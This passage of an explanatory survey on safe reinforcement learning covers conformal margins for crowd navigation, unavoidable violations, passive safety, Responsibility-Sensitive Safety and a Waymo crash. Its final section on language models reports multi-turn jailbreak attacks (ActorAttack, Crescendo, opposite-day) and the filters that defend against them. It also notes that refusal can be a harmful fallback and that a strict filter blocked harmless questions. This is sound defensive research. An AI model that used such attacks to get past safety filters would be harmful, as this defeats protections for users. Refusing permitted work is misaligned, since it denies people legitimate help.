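The proof requires the new error to come from the same conditions as the old ones. *When Environments Shift* (2026) gives several reasons why this may fail, including changes in traffic density, road visibility and social norms. It also mentions the way agents influence each other, which is a special problem because the agent can cause the change itself.

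Suppose a designer records forecast errors for pedestrians crossing in front of a slow car and uses them to set a safety margin. With this margin, the car can plan a faster route, and pedestrians respond to the faster car by stopping or stepping back. The recorded errors are then no longer representative of the errors in the new forecasts. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem, because the margin determines the plan and the plan determines which margin is correct. The problem cannot arise with an exogenous variable, because the car's plan does not affect that variable.

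Recalibrating after each change may come too late for the next run. In an invented example, pedestrians step further from their predicted path when the car passes closer. If the car plans with a margin of r metres, a margin of 1.2 − 0.5r metres would cover 90% of the errors. A car that starts with a margin of 2 metres would therefore recalibrate to 0.2 metres, but on the next run it would need 1.1 metres to cover 90% of the errors.

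| Round | Recalibrate only: margin used | Margin needed | Allow for the reaction: margin used | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With a margin of 2 metres, the car keeps well away from pedestrians, so they hardly react and a margin of 0.2 metres seems sufficient. When the car adopts the smaller margin, the pedestrians react strongly and 0.2 metres is far too small. Over further rounds the margin approaches 0.8 metres, but every second margin is smaller than it should be.

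The right-hand columns follow the rule of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, which allows for the reaction in advance. If q is the margin calibrated on the latest runs, the next margin r′ must satisfy:

r′ ≥ q + κ |r′ − r|

κ limits how much the forecast error can change per unit change in the margin. Here κ = 0.5, so the smallest margin the data permit after round 0 is (0.2 + 0.5 × 2) / 1.5 = 0.8 metres. The car still shortens its route, but it keeps at least this margin.

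The margin will be too small if the designer sets κ too low. With κ at 0.2, for example, the rule would give a margin of 0.5 metres, but the pedestrians' reaction would require 0.95 metres. The method also needs an initial margin that is known to be safe, and it assumes that a small change in the plan causes only a proportionate change in behaviour. A driver who suddenly switches from making room to blocking would violate that assumption.

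Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, with 1,000 runs per round. The target was 90% coverage, meaning that the pedestrian stays within the margin around the forecast in 90% of runs. With the rule, the margin shrank to about 0.78 and coverage stayed at the target. With recalibration alone, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds and recovered later. Methods that never updated their calibration also had coverage near zero, but their planning costs were lower because their margins were smaller. Because the simulated pedestrian moves away from the car, a missed forecast does not necessarily lead to a collision.

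In the other test, a drone flew among five other drones. The rule reduced the margin from 8 metres to about 1 metre over five rounds, and the total reward rose from about 1.6 to 2.68. Every method stayed safe in 100% of runs because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves, so the test is evidence that the rule improves performance but not that it improves safety. The test also used κ = 0.6, whereas the proof that the margins converge requires κ below one third.

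Other methods look for a margin that remains correct after everyone has reacted to it. Binny and Dixit start without a margin and alternate between collecting runs and recalibrating. They prove that this process converges if the reaction to a change in the margin is always smaller than the change itself. In simulations with two and three agents, success rates were up to 9.6% higher than with other conformal methods. The guarantee applies once the process has converged, and the table above shows what can happen before then.

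Huang and colleagues recalibrate the margins in a simulator before the robot moves. The robot makes a plan, simulates how people would respond to it, calculates new margins from the forecast errors in that simulation, and plans again. This avoids testing unsafe margins on real people, but the margins are only as accurate as the simulation of people's reactions. The robot also executes its latest plan using margins calculated from reactions to the previous plan, so the two plans need to be nearly the same.

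### Adjusting the margin during operation

Adaptive conformal prediction updates the margin after every observation. A common rule is:

r ← r + γ (miss − α)

Here miss is 1 if the latest error exceeded r and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.1 metres, a miss increases the margin by 9 centimetres and a hit reduces it by 1 centimetre. The margin therefore settles at a level that gives one miss for every nine hits, whatever caused the errors. It can adapt to pedestrians who react to the robot, but only after some forecasts have missed.

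The guarantee covers the long-run share of misses, not each moment. If one day in ten is stormy, a margin could fail on every stormy day, hold on all the others, and still reach 90%. Huang and colleagues add that a robot may need to operate for a long time before the average approaches its target.

A margin can also grow until no route satisfies the constraint. In *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026), the planner treats the margins as penalties, so it always returns a plan. A separate check requires every step of the plan to respect the margins. If the plan fails, the robot checks a short list of alternatives, such as slowing, turning or holding its position. If they all fail, it brakes and records that it had no certified action.

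Their theorem limits the share of steps at which the robot is too close to someone:

share of violations ≤ δ + r_T + share of steps with a missed pedestrian or no certified action

Here δ is the target error rate and r_T is an extra allowance that shrinks roughly like 1/log T, where T is the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. If the robot has no certified action at 20% of steps, a target of 10% becomes a limit of at least 30%. Unusually, Guo and colleagues count these steps explicitly instead of assuming that braking is always safe.

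### Collisions avoided and time lost

*Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* combines adaptive margins with PPO-Lagrangian. The policy receives each forecast and its margin as inputs, and the margins also set the size of the areas that the constraint discourages the robot from entering. The paper compares this method with two simpler versions of the same agent in a simulated crowd of 20 people. One does not use the margins at all. The other sees them but has no constraint. Each entry gives the collision rate and the average travel time:

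| Test | No margins | Margins as inputs only | Margins and constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conditions as training | 7.3%, 12.9 s | 5.9%, 13.4 s | 2.9%, 17.5 s |
| One person in five may move at up to 2 m/s | 25.8%, 13.3 s | 23.0%, 14.1 s | 12.8%, 18.3 s |
| People follow a different walking model | 4.3%, 12.4 s | 2.6%, 13.1 s | 1.0%, 18.2 s |
| People walk in groups | 28.9%, 14.9 s | 16.9%, 15.7 s | 5.7%, 20.2 s |

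Giving the policy an estimate of how uncertain its forecasts were reduced the collision rate by between 11% and 42%, depending on the test. Adding the constraint reduced the remaining rate by 45% to 66%. The constraint also made trips longer, by 31% under training conditions. These figures come from three training runs per method, and the results for groups varied considerably between runs.

With an adaptive margin, a simple forecast was about as safe as a sophisticated one. The figures in the last column are for a neural network that predicts how people will move. A much simpler forecast, which assumes that each person keeps moving at the same velocity, gave collision rates of 3.7%, 12.8%, 1.4% and 5.4% in the four tests.

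*Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* changes the margin from a circle to an ellipse, because forecast errors are often larger in one direction, such as along a person's path. If errors reach 0.8 metres along the path but only 0.2 metres across it, a circle that covers them has an area of 2.0 square metres, while an ellipse has an area of 0.5. The method learns the direction and proportions of the ellipse from past errors and uses the adaptive rule to set its size.

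The paper also bases its safety penalty on the worst episodes, as described earlier. A version that has this penalty but keeps the circles separates the two effects. The collision rates under unfamiliar conditions were:

| Test | Earlier method | New penalty, circles | New penalty, ellipses |
|---|---|---|---|
| People cross the robot's route from both sides | 26.8% | 25.5% | 21.4% |
| People merge into a narrow area | 19.9% | 15.2% | 13.3% |
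| Most people speed up during the run | 30.1% | 25.1% | 24.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from the ellipses when people cross the robot's route, and from the new penalty in the other two tests. The ellipses did not slow the robot. Its average trip under training conditions took 17.0 seconds, compared with 17.5 for the earlier method, although it spent more of that time close to people.

The margins covered fewer errors than the 90% intended. In the crossing test, the ellipses covered an average of 81% of positions one step ahead and 79% two steps ahead, while the circles covered 77% and 73%. The designers had capped the size of the margins so that the robot could still find a way through, but this cap removes the formal guarantee.

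Coverage also fell well below these averages at times. Forty steps into the crossing test, the circles covered only 52% of positions one step ahead and the ellipses 74%. By step 80, the margins had grown in response to the errors, and coverage for both was back to about 90%. But the robot had already spent part of its trip relying on forecasts that failed far more often than the designer intended.

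## Violations that no action could have prevented

A failed forecast, or a storm that begins when a reservoir is already too full, can leave an agent with no action that guarantees safety. The agent still has to act, and some actions lead to much worse violations than others. Anyone evaluating the agent afterwards has to separate the violations it could have prevented from the rest.

### Tracing an overflow to its causes

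Suppose the reservoir, which holds 100 units, is at level 90 when a storm begins, and the storm brings 16 units a day for three days. If the operator releases the maximum of 10 units a day, the level ends at 90 + 48 − 30 = 108, so 8 units overflow. If the operator releases only 7 units a day, the level ends at 117, so 17 units overflow. After the storm began, the operator could have prevented 9 of those 17 units of overflow.

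The other 8 were unavoidable once the level was 90, but earlier action might have prevented them. The highest safe level at the beginning of a storm is 82, so letting it reach 90 may have been a mistake. Suppose the level was 88 a day earlier, when one more dry day was certain, and 4 units flowed in. A full release would have brought the level down to 82, but the operator released only 2 units.

The overflow can be divided among these decisions by calculating, after each one, the smallest overflow that the operator could still achieve:

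| Decision | Smallest overflow still achievable | Added by this decision |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last dry day | 0 | – |
| Release 2 on the last dry day | 8 | 8 |
| Release 7 on the first storm day | 11 | 3 |
| Release 7 on the second storm day | 14 | 3 |
| Release 7 on the third storm day | 17 | 3 |

The operator could therefore have avoided all 17 units by acting from the last dry day onward. If a new operator had taken over at level 90 just as the storm began, they could not have avoided 8 of those units.

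These figures are based on the storm that occurred. If it had ended after one day, releasing 7 units would have left the level at 99, with no overflow, even though the operator took the same risk. To judge the decision, an assessor has to consider every storm the operator needed to allow for, not just the one that occurred.

"Unavoidable" can also mean either that no action is guaranteed to prevent a violation or that a violation will happen whatever the agent does. An overflow from level 90 is unavoidable in the first sense, because the operator cannot rule it out, though a short storm may still pass without one. Fraichard and Asama (2004) use the stricter sense in *Inevitable Collision States. A Step Towards Safer Robots?*, where a robot in an inevitable collision state eventually hits an obstacle whatever path it takes, given how the obstacles move.

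Higher speed makes these states much more common. The textbook section *The region of inevitable collision* notes that the region grows with the square of the speed. The car in the earlier braking example needed about 16 metres to stop, but at half the speed it would need about 4.

An agent's knowledge also limits which violations it can prevent. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) shows that an agent with a less uncertain model can guarantee safety for a larger set of states and actions. An agent with a more uncertain model may therefore not know of any safe action, even when one exists.

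### Choosing the least bad outcome

When no action can prevent a violation, an agent needs a different objective. The obvious one is to minimize the violation, which can be measured in at least two ways. One is the peak violation, the highest value that k reaches, and another is the total violation, the discounted sum that D-ATACOM learns to predict.

Suppose one policy exceeds a limit by 5 units once, while another exceeds it by 4 units at every step forever. The second has the lower peak, but with γ = 0.9 its discounted total is 40, compared with 5 for the first. The peak may be the better measure for collisions, where one hard impact can do more damage than several light ones. The total is better for harm that accumulates, such as exposure to a pollutant.

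Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning (RCRL), a 2022 method, minimises the peak violation in states where a violation is unavoidable. Ganai, Gong and colleagues object in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (NeurIPS 2023) that this may leave the agent in violation indefinitely. Minimising the peak also gives a weak training signal, because reducing the violation at any moment other than the worst does not change the peak.

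Their method, RESPO, uses the total instead. It first learns p(s), an estimate of the probability that even the safest policy will violate the constraint at some point after state s. The target for p(s) is 1 if s is itself a violation, and otherwise the discounted estimate for the next state. The policy then maximises:

(1 − p)(V_r − λV_c) − pV_c

V_r is the expected total reward and V_c is the expected total violation. If p = 0, this is the ordinary Lagrangian method with a budget of zero. If p = 1, reward has no effect and the agent only reduces violations.

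For deterministic problems, Ganai and colleagues prove that the best policy under this objective returns to safety whenever possible, provided γ is close enough to 1. For example, an agent might choose between one violation of 5 units followed by safety and a violation of 1 unit at every step forever. The second option has a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ). This is 10 when γ = 0.9, so the agent returns to safety, but about 3.3 when γ = 0.7, which is less than 5, so the agent never returns.

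The estimate p has to change more slowly than the policy but faster than λ. If p changes too fast, it describes the current policy instead of the safest one, and if it changes too slowly, λ may become very large in the meantime. In experiments, either error made the agent overcautious.

Ganai and colleagues compared RESPO with eight other methods on six simulated tasks. RESPO generally earned the most reward among the safe methods and had few violations, with none on a running task. On a task with moving obstacles, RCRL earned slightly more reward but had over three times as many violations. A version of RESPO that minimised peak cost instead of total cost also had high total costs. This supports the argument for minimising the total, although the comparison uses the same measure that standard RESPO is trained to reduce.

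RESPO is less convincing when chance determines whether a violation occurs. In the earlier example of storms that exceed the gates' capacity, overflows occur in 6% of episodes even under the best policy, so p = 0.06 at the start. The objective gives most of its weight to a constraint of zero expected cost, which no policy can meet, so λ would probably rise to whatever cap the designer set.

### Recovery without a separate policy

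One option is a switching filter like those described earlier, which replaces the task policy with a recovery policy in dangerous states. The designer must decide when to switch. Yang and colleagues describe a version that learned the switching rule from recorded data, and they note that its effectiveness depends heavily on how well the data cover dangerous situations.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, use a single filter for both cases. A critic learns Q(s, a), the lowest peak violation possible after action a. The filter then learns to turn the task policy's proposal into the action that minimises:

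‖a − a_task‖² + λ max(0, Q(s, a) + δ)

Here δ is a small margin. If some action is safe, a large λ makes the filter choose a safe action close to the proposal. If no action is safe, the second term is positive for every action, and the filter chooses one with a low predicted peak. If the minimisation is exact, that peak exceeds the lowest possible predicted peak by at most D²/λ, where D is the largest distance between any two actions. When actions range from −1 to 1 and λ = 100, the excess is at most 0.04.

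The task policy trains only for reward, but the filter changes its actions during training, so it learns to work within the filter's limits.

Zhang and colleagues first tested FAITH on a point that moves along a line and must stay between −1 and 1. Its acceleration is limited to 1, and the reward is highest at −2 and 2, outside the safe range. A point at 0.9 moving outwards at speed 1 cannot stop before 1.4, so a violation of 0.4 is unavoidable. Of 4,096 test episodes, 350 began in states like this.

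| Controller | Safe episodes, from safe starts | Average peak violation, from unsafe starts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimal controller | 100% | 0.1499 |
| FAITH | 100% | 0.1499 |
| FAITH with a quarter of the maximum λ | 0.01% | 0.3313 |

Because the exact solution is known, avoidable violations can be separated from unavoidable ones in these results. Essentially all of FAITH's average violation of 0.1499 was unavoidable. With the smaller λ, the average violation was 0.3313, and more than half of it was avoidable.

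A harder test used a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints. A push knocked the robot off balance near a zone that represented a person, and it had to keep every part of its body out of the zone. Zhang and colleagues did not count a fall as unsafe. With FAITH, the robot stayed out of the zone in 85.45% of episodes, compared with 21.53% without a filter and 84.52% with the best filter based on a simplified model of the robot. After hard pushes, the robot using FAITH gave up its balance and fell away from the zone, which lowered its reward.

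In the episodes where every method failed, the robot intruded about 40% less deeply with FAITH than without a filter, but only about 7% less deeply than with the best alternative. The results varied too much between episodes for the 7% difference to be good evidence that FAITH is better. Intrusion depth also doesn't measure how hard the robot hits someone, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assess injuries.

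FAITH assumes that the state and action fully determine what happens next, so its critic does not account for hostile disturbances. It therefore continues RESPO's work on unavoidable violations, but not the earlier work on adversaries. Other recent methods apply similar ideas to different kinds of training. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) learns from recorded data and minimises the size of future violations in unsafe states. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses recovery updates during training when no nearby policy can meet its limit on rare, large costs. These updates reduce those costs while keeping the average cost within its own limit or, if that is impossible, reduce the average cost first.

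### Guaranteeing less around people

A robot among people cannot make a useful guarantee against everything they might do. Fraichard, a roboticist at the French research institute Inria, explains that a cautious planner treats every place a person could reach as occupied, and that area grows with time. Someone who can move at 2 metres per second could be anywhere within 10 metres after five seconds. In a crowd, these areas soon cover everything, and the planner finds no safe path.

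His motto is "Better guarantee less than guarantee nothing". Passive safety guarantees only that the robot will be at rest if a collision occurs. With v as the robot's speed and k > 0 meaning a collision, the constraint becomes:

min{ k(q, z), |v| } ≤ 0

A stationary robot always satisfies this constraint, whatever anyone else does, so the agent can comply by stopping in time. That requires knowing how fast people can move. A robot that travels at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 0.6 seconds and 0.35 metres to stop. Someone approaching at 2 metres per second covers 1.2 metres in that time, so the robot must start reacting when the gap is at least 1.55 metres.

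Fraichard points out that there would be no collisions if everything that moves were passively safe, but people are not. A passively safe robot can also still cause harm by stopping in a bad place. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues therefore also prove a stronger guarantee, passive friendly safety, in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016). It requires the robot to stop in time and to leave others enough room to avoid it, given their reaction time and braking power. A robot that stops directly in front of a cyclist may be passively safe without meeting this stronger standard.

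Stopping can also harm people who are not about to collide with the vehicle. Koopman and Widen (2024) cite reports that robotaxis in San Francisco obstructed emergency services, in some cases by stopping in place when they could not handle a situation safely.

### A following distance based on reasonable assumptions

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a car with other vehicles on every side. No action the car takes can guarantee that it won't be hit. Cars on a motorway cannot rely on stopping whenever another vehicle might hit them, and only "staying in the parking lot" would rule out such situations.

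Their alternative is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which they developed at Mobileye, a driving-technology company. It aims to ensure that the car never causes an accident, as long as other road users stay within reasonable limits. RSS thus shrinks the set of disturbances until a guarantee is possible. Its rules include not hitting anyone from behind, taking care where visibility is limited, and avoiding any accident the car can without causing another.

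The first rule leads to a minimum following distance:

d = max{ 0, v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f) }

The rear car travels at v_r and the front car at v_f. During its response time ρ, the rear car may accelerate at up to a, and it then brakes at a rate of at least b_r. The front car brakes at a rate of at most b_f.

Suppose that both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_r = 5 and b_f = 8, all three in metres per second squared. The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it brakes and 44.1 metres while braking. The front car needs 25 metres to stop, so the required gap is 10.25 + 44.1 − 25 = 29.35 metres. The result depends strongly on what the rear car assumes about the front one:

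| Hardest braking by the front car | Required gap |
|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 14.35 m |
| 8 m/s² | 29.35 m |
| 10 m/s² | 34.35 m |
| It stops instantly | 54.35 m |

If the rear car keeps a gap of 29.35 metres and the front car brakes at 10 m/s², they collide, even though the rear car has followed the rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the braking limits the rule assumes, because a driver cannot know how well the car in front can brake.

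Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) point out in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that the formula also misses some collisions. It compares where the cars stop, but they may collide before then if the rear car brakes harder. For example, suppose the rear car travels at 30 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the front car travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². Ignoring response time, the formula requires a gap of 6.25 metres. But the rear car gains 12.5 metres before the speeds become equal, so it hits the front car before either stops. The original proof excludes this case by assuming that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. Koopman and colleagues add a condition that covers it.

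They also question how a car could determine its own limits. Worn tyres, hot brakes, ice or a downhill slope may all reduce b_r. A car always set for the worst of these conditions may have to keep such a long distance that nobody would want to use it.

### Why blame is a poor measure of harm

A guarantee never to cause an accident may not prevent many injuries. Koopman, in *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, imagines a robotaxi that brakes harder than people expect, so other drivers often run into it from behind. It might have twice as many crashes as a human driver without being at fault in any of them, and the lack of fault would not make its passengers safer. He adds that if only at-fault crashes count, a company has less reason to avoid crashes caused by other people's mistakes, and that companies should not decide for themselves who was at fault.

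Supporters of fault-based measures reply that a company should not be held responsible for crashes it did not cause, and that the fault-based rate might indicate how safe the roads would be if every car were a robotaxi. Another defence of RSS is that it requires the car to avoid a collision, whoever made the first mistake, if it can do so without causing another.

Absolute safety is impossible, which justifies writing the car's rules under limited assumptions but not leaving crashes out of the results. A designer can use RSS to control the car and still count every crash. Koopman likewise proposes reporting both rates, since comparing them could show whether robotaxis reduce harm or only shift the blame.

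Whether any action could have prevented a violation can depend on when the assessment begins. In January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo's *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reports that the child had minor injuries.

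In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman objects that this comparison starts when the child becomes visible. A careful driver might already have slowed down, because it was drop-off time and children and double-parked cars were nearby. The US road-safety regulator opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for those conditions.

A rough calculation supports the objection. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls in proportion to the distance travelled. A car that braked just as hard from the same point, but at √(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 miles per hour, would have stopped just before contact. This does not prove that a slightly slower car would have missed the child, because the published speeds are approximate and the child was also moving. Still, the collision may have been avoidable a few seconds earlier, even if it was unavoidable once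 the child appeared.

### Measuring avoidable violations

A single violation rate mixes the agent's mistakes with the conditions it happened to face. In this invented example, two operators manage reservoirs where even the best policy overflows in 30% of storms and never in calm weather:

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a storm | 40% | 10% |
| Overflow rate in storms | 32% | 45% |
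| Overflow rate in calm weather | 0.5% | 5% |
| Overall rate | 13.1% | 9.0% |
| Lowest achievable overall rate | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Avoidable part | 1.1% | 6.0% |

Operator B has the lower violation rate overall but the higher rate in each kind of weather. Reporting the rate separately for each kind of weather reveals this even if nobody knows the lowest achievable rate.

The rate of unavoidable violations is usually unknown, but an evaluator can bound it. Any policy's violation rate is an upper bound, because the best policy does at least as well. In the humanoid test, FAITH failed in 14.55% of episodes, so at most about that share was unavoidable. A planner given the whole future in advance provides a lower bound. It could empty a reservoir before a storm that no real operator could have foreseen, so a real policy may be unable to match its result. The evaluator cannot tell how much of the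 violation between these bounds was avoidable.

Replay compares policies more directly by keeping the recorded values of z and calculating what would have happened to q under another policy. With the recorded inflow of 16 units a day, for example, raising releases from 7 units a day to 10 reduces the overflow from 17 units to 8. Both policies face the same storm, so the reduction is due to the policy rather than luck.

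As with ExAQ, this is valid because the inflow is exogenous and the operator knows how releases change the level. The evaluator should also give the replayed policy only the information that was available at the time.

When z is reactive, replay can make a policy look either less safe or safer than it is. Suppose a recorded driver follows 15 metres behind a car, both travelling at 20 metres per second. If the new policy slows the car to 15 metres per second, the recorded driver continues at 20 and hits it three seconds later, although a real driver would probably have braked. If the recorded driver instead braked to let a cautious car merge, the replayed driver will also brake for an aggressive one, and the aggressive policy may look safer than it is.

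A simulator with reactive drivers can reduce this problem, but only if their reactions to the new policy are realistic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a simulator can predict one policy's accident rate accurately and still fail for another. The new policy might occasionally do something odd that confuses human drivers in a way the simulator does not represent.

Testing on real roads avoids that problem but takes far longer. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that a car would need to drive about 30 billion miles to check a target of one fatality per billion hours. Any change to its planning software would require driving the same distance again, because other drivers might react differently to the new version.

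## Language models: prompts, users and tools as uncontrolled variables

A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, also acts under conditions it does not set. Its action is the text it writes. The uncontrolled variables are the prompt, the user's next message and, if the model can operate other software, the reply from each tool. A constraint on harm has the form

C(x, y) ≤ 0

where x is the prompt, y is the model's answer, and C is a score that is positive when the answer is harmful. The same answer can be safe for one prompt and harmful for another, so the constraint is partially controllable.

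When a user asks only one question, the prompt is exogenous because the answer cannot change it. The model can usually satisfy the constraint by refusing to answer. In a longer conversation, the user's next message is reactive and may be adversarial. *Robust Critics* (2026) points out that the model cannot observe whether a user is benign or hostile, so it has to infer this from the conversation.

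### Harm averaged over prompts

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on a reward learned from people's preferences between answers. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) adds a constraint on harm. Annotators ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Dai and colleagues trained a reward model R and a cost model C on these judgements.

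They first required C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt and every answer the model might give. This is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they replaced it with an average:

E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

The designer makes the constraint stricter by raising d, and training adjusts a Lagrange multiplier λ as described earlier.

Suppose that d = 0 and there are ten equally common prompts. Nine safe answers have a cost of −0.2 each and one harmful answer has a cost of 1.5, so the average is (9 × −0.2 + 1.5) / 10 = −0.03. The safe answers offset the harmful one, so the policy satisfies the constraint and λ falls. An ordinary CMDP with a zero budget would not allow this, because its costs cannot be negative.

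Raising d to 0.1 would rule out this policy, but the model could comply again by making the nine safe answers more cautious. If those answers were at −0.3 each, the average would be −0.12 with the harmful answer unchanged. The result also depends on which prompts users send. With the original answers, the average becomes positive if the difficult prompt's share rises from 10% to 12%.

Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of training to Alpaca-7B, an early chat model. On their evaluation prompts, the share of answers that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. This result doesn't guarantee a similar rate on other prompts, and it covers only single-turn conversations.

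### Penalising each harmful answer

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this offsetting "safety compensation". Their method, RePO, uses a rectified penalty that counts only positive costs:

maximise E[ R(x, y) − λ max(0, C(x, y)) ] − β KL(π, π_ref)

The last term keeps the model π close to its starting version π_ref. In the ten-prompt example, the safe answers now contribute zero and the average penalised cost is 0.15, so the violation is visible.

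RePO divides each training batch into safe and unsafe answers. For safe answers, the objective is helpfulness alone. For unsafe answers, it is (reward − λ × cost) / (1 + λ), so with λ = 4, helpfulness has a weight of 20% and reducing harm 80%. λ rises whenever a batch contains a harmful answer and never falls, but the designer sets a maximum.

Peng and colleagues prove that their formulation is equivalent to requiring C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt in the dataset and every answer the model can give. The proof places no upper limit on λ, so it does not guarantee that a trained model is safe. A standard language model also gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so it cannot meet the requirement exactly if it samples freely.

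The experiments compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO, another method that constrains average harm:

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
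| Llama3.2-3B | Initial fine-tuning only | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

Safe RLHF shows the compensation effect. On Alpaca-7B, the average cost of its answers was far below zero, yet 9.4% of them had a positive cost. RePO reduced this share to 3.9% and raised the helpfulness score, whereas Safe RLHF lowered the score slightly.

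The cost model's results are somewhat biased towards RePO, because the same model supplied the penalty during training. GPT-4, a more independent judge, also ranked RePO first but rated far fewer answers as safe. It judged a different mix of prompts, so errors in the cost model don't explain the whole gap.

Later methods change the constraint or apply it at a different stage. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one method that requires high confidence in safety and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates an answer.

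### Filtering messages as a conversation develops

Checking each message separately can miss a gradual change in a conversation. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), models' rate of safe answers began to fall after three or four turns. In long conversations, the rate kept falling even as more of the simulated user's messages became safe. A safety filter therefore needs a state that records the earlier conversation.

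Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, represent the conversation as a list of 768 numbers. A pretrained network converts each message into numbers that reflect its meaning, and another network uses them to update the state. A third network predicts how a judge would rate the next answer if the user sent message u in state s. The risk score is:

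ρ(s, u) = P(unsafe rating) − P(most likely safe rating)

The barrier function takes the worst possible next message and adds a threshold η:

φ(s) = max over u of ρ(s, u) + η

If φ is negative, no message in the allowed set should produce a harmful answer. During use, the filter checks only the message the user sends, and blocks it before it reaches the model if ρ + η is zero or more. A robot has no equivalent option, because it cannot stop a pedestrian from taking the next step.

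Hu and colleagues prove that the conversation remains safe if φ is negative now and would still be negative after any message in the allowed set. They acknowledge that this set is hard to define, and instead train on recorded attacks, which they assume are the worst possible messages. The theorem therefore guarantees safety only if this assumption holds and the learned networks are accurate.

They tested the filter against three published attack methods. The results for Llama-3-8B were:

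| | No filter | Filter, η = 0 | Filter, η = 0.001 | Safety fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack success | 42.5% | 12.0% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| Crescendo success | 45.0% | 36.0% | 18.0% | 26.5% |
| Opposite-day success | 40.5% | 31.0% | 15.0% | 44.0% |
| Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 66.0 | 64.5 | 46.7 | 63.3 |

The stricter filter stopped more attacks but lowered the knowledge score by almost 20 points. Since the two thresholds differ by only 0.001, many harmless questions must have had risk scores very close to the limit. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to the filter blocking unfamiliar general-knowledge questions asked without context.

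The filter also made attacks less successful on models it had not been trained on. With the stricter threshold, the three attack success rates for GPT-4o fell from 56.5–72.5% to 3.5–32.5%. When training left out two of the attack methods, the filter still reduced their success rates on Llama-3-8B to 17.5% and 15.0%. But GPT-4o both labelled the training data and judged the tests, so anything it tends to miss would affect both.

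*BarrierSteer* (2026) corrects the model's internal representations as the model generates text, instead of blocking messages. It was also tested against an adaptive attack, optimised specifically against defended models. Stronger correction reduced the success of fixed attacks to zero and often helped against the adaptive one. These results come from tests that do not cover every attack a user might find.

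### Replacing an unsafe action

Refusing is a poor fallback when the model is already controlling something. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that refuses to steer a car heading towards an obstacle. The paper's filter, ReGuard, therefore supplies a replacement action.

The state encodes the agent's recent observations and actions, which are all text. The safety margin measures a real outcome, such as the distance to an obstacle or the money left in a budget. A small language model learns to predict the lowest margin that will follow each action, using almost the same discounted target as the adversarially trained critics described earlier. If the predicted margin is positive, the filter allows the agent's action. Otherwise, it generates another action by combining an ordinary language model's word choices with the learned safety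 values.

In a shopping test, an agent could remove up to five items before checkout and had to bring the total below $50. Removing a cheap item lowers the total immediately but may leave too few removals for the expensive ones, so the filter has to account for later steps. ReGuard succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the same small model without safety training. GPT-4o also succeeded from seven without special training, but eight cases are too few to compare the methods reliably.

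A driving simulation was more demanding. Here each safety policy steered the vehicle throughout:

| Safety policy | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
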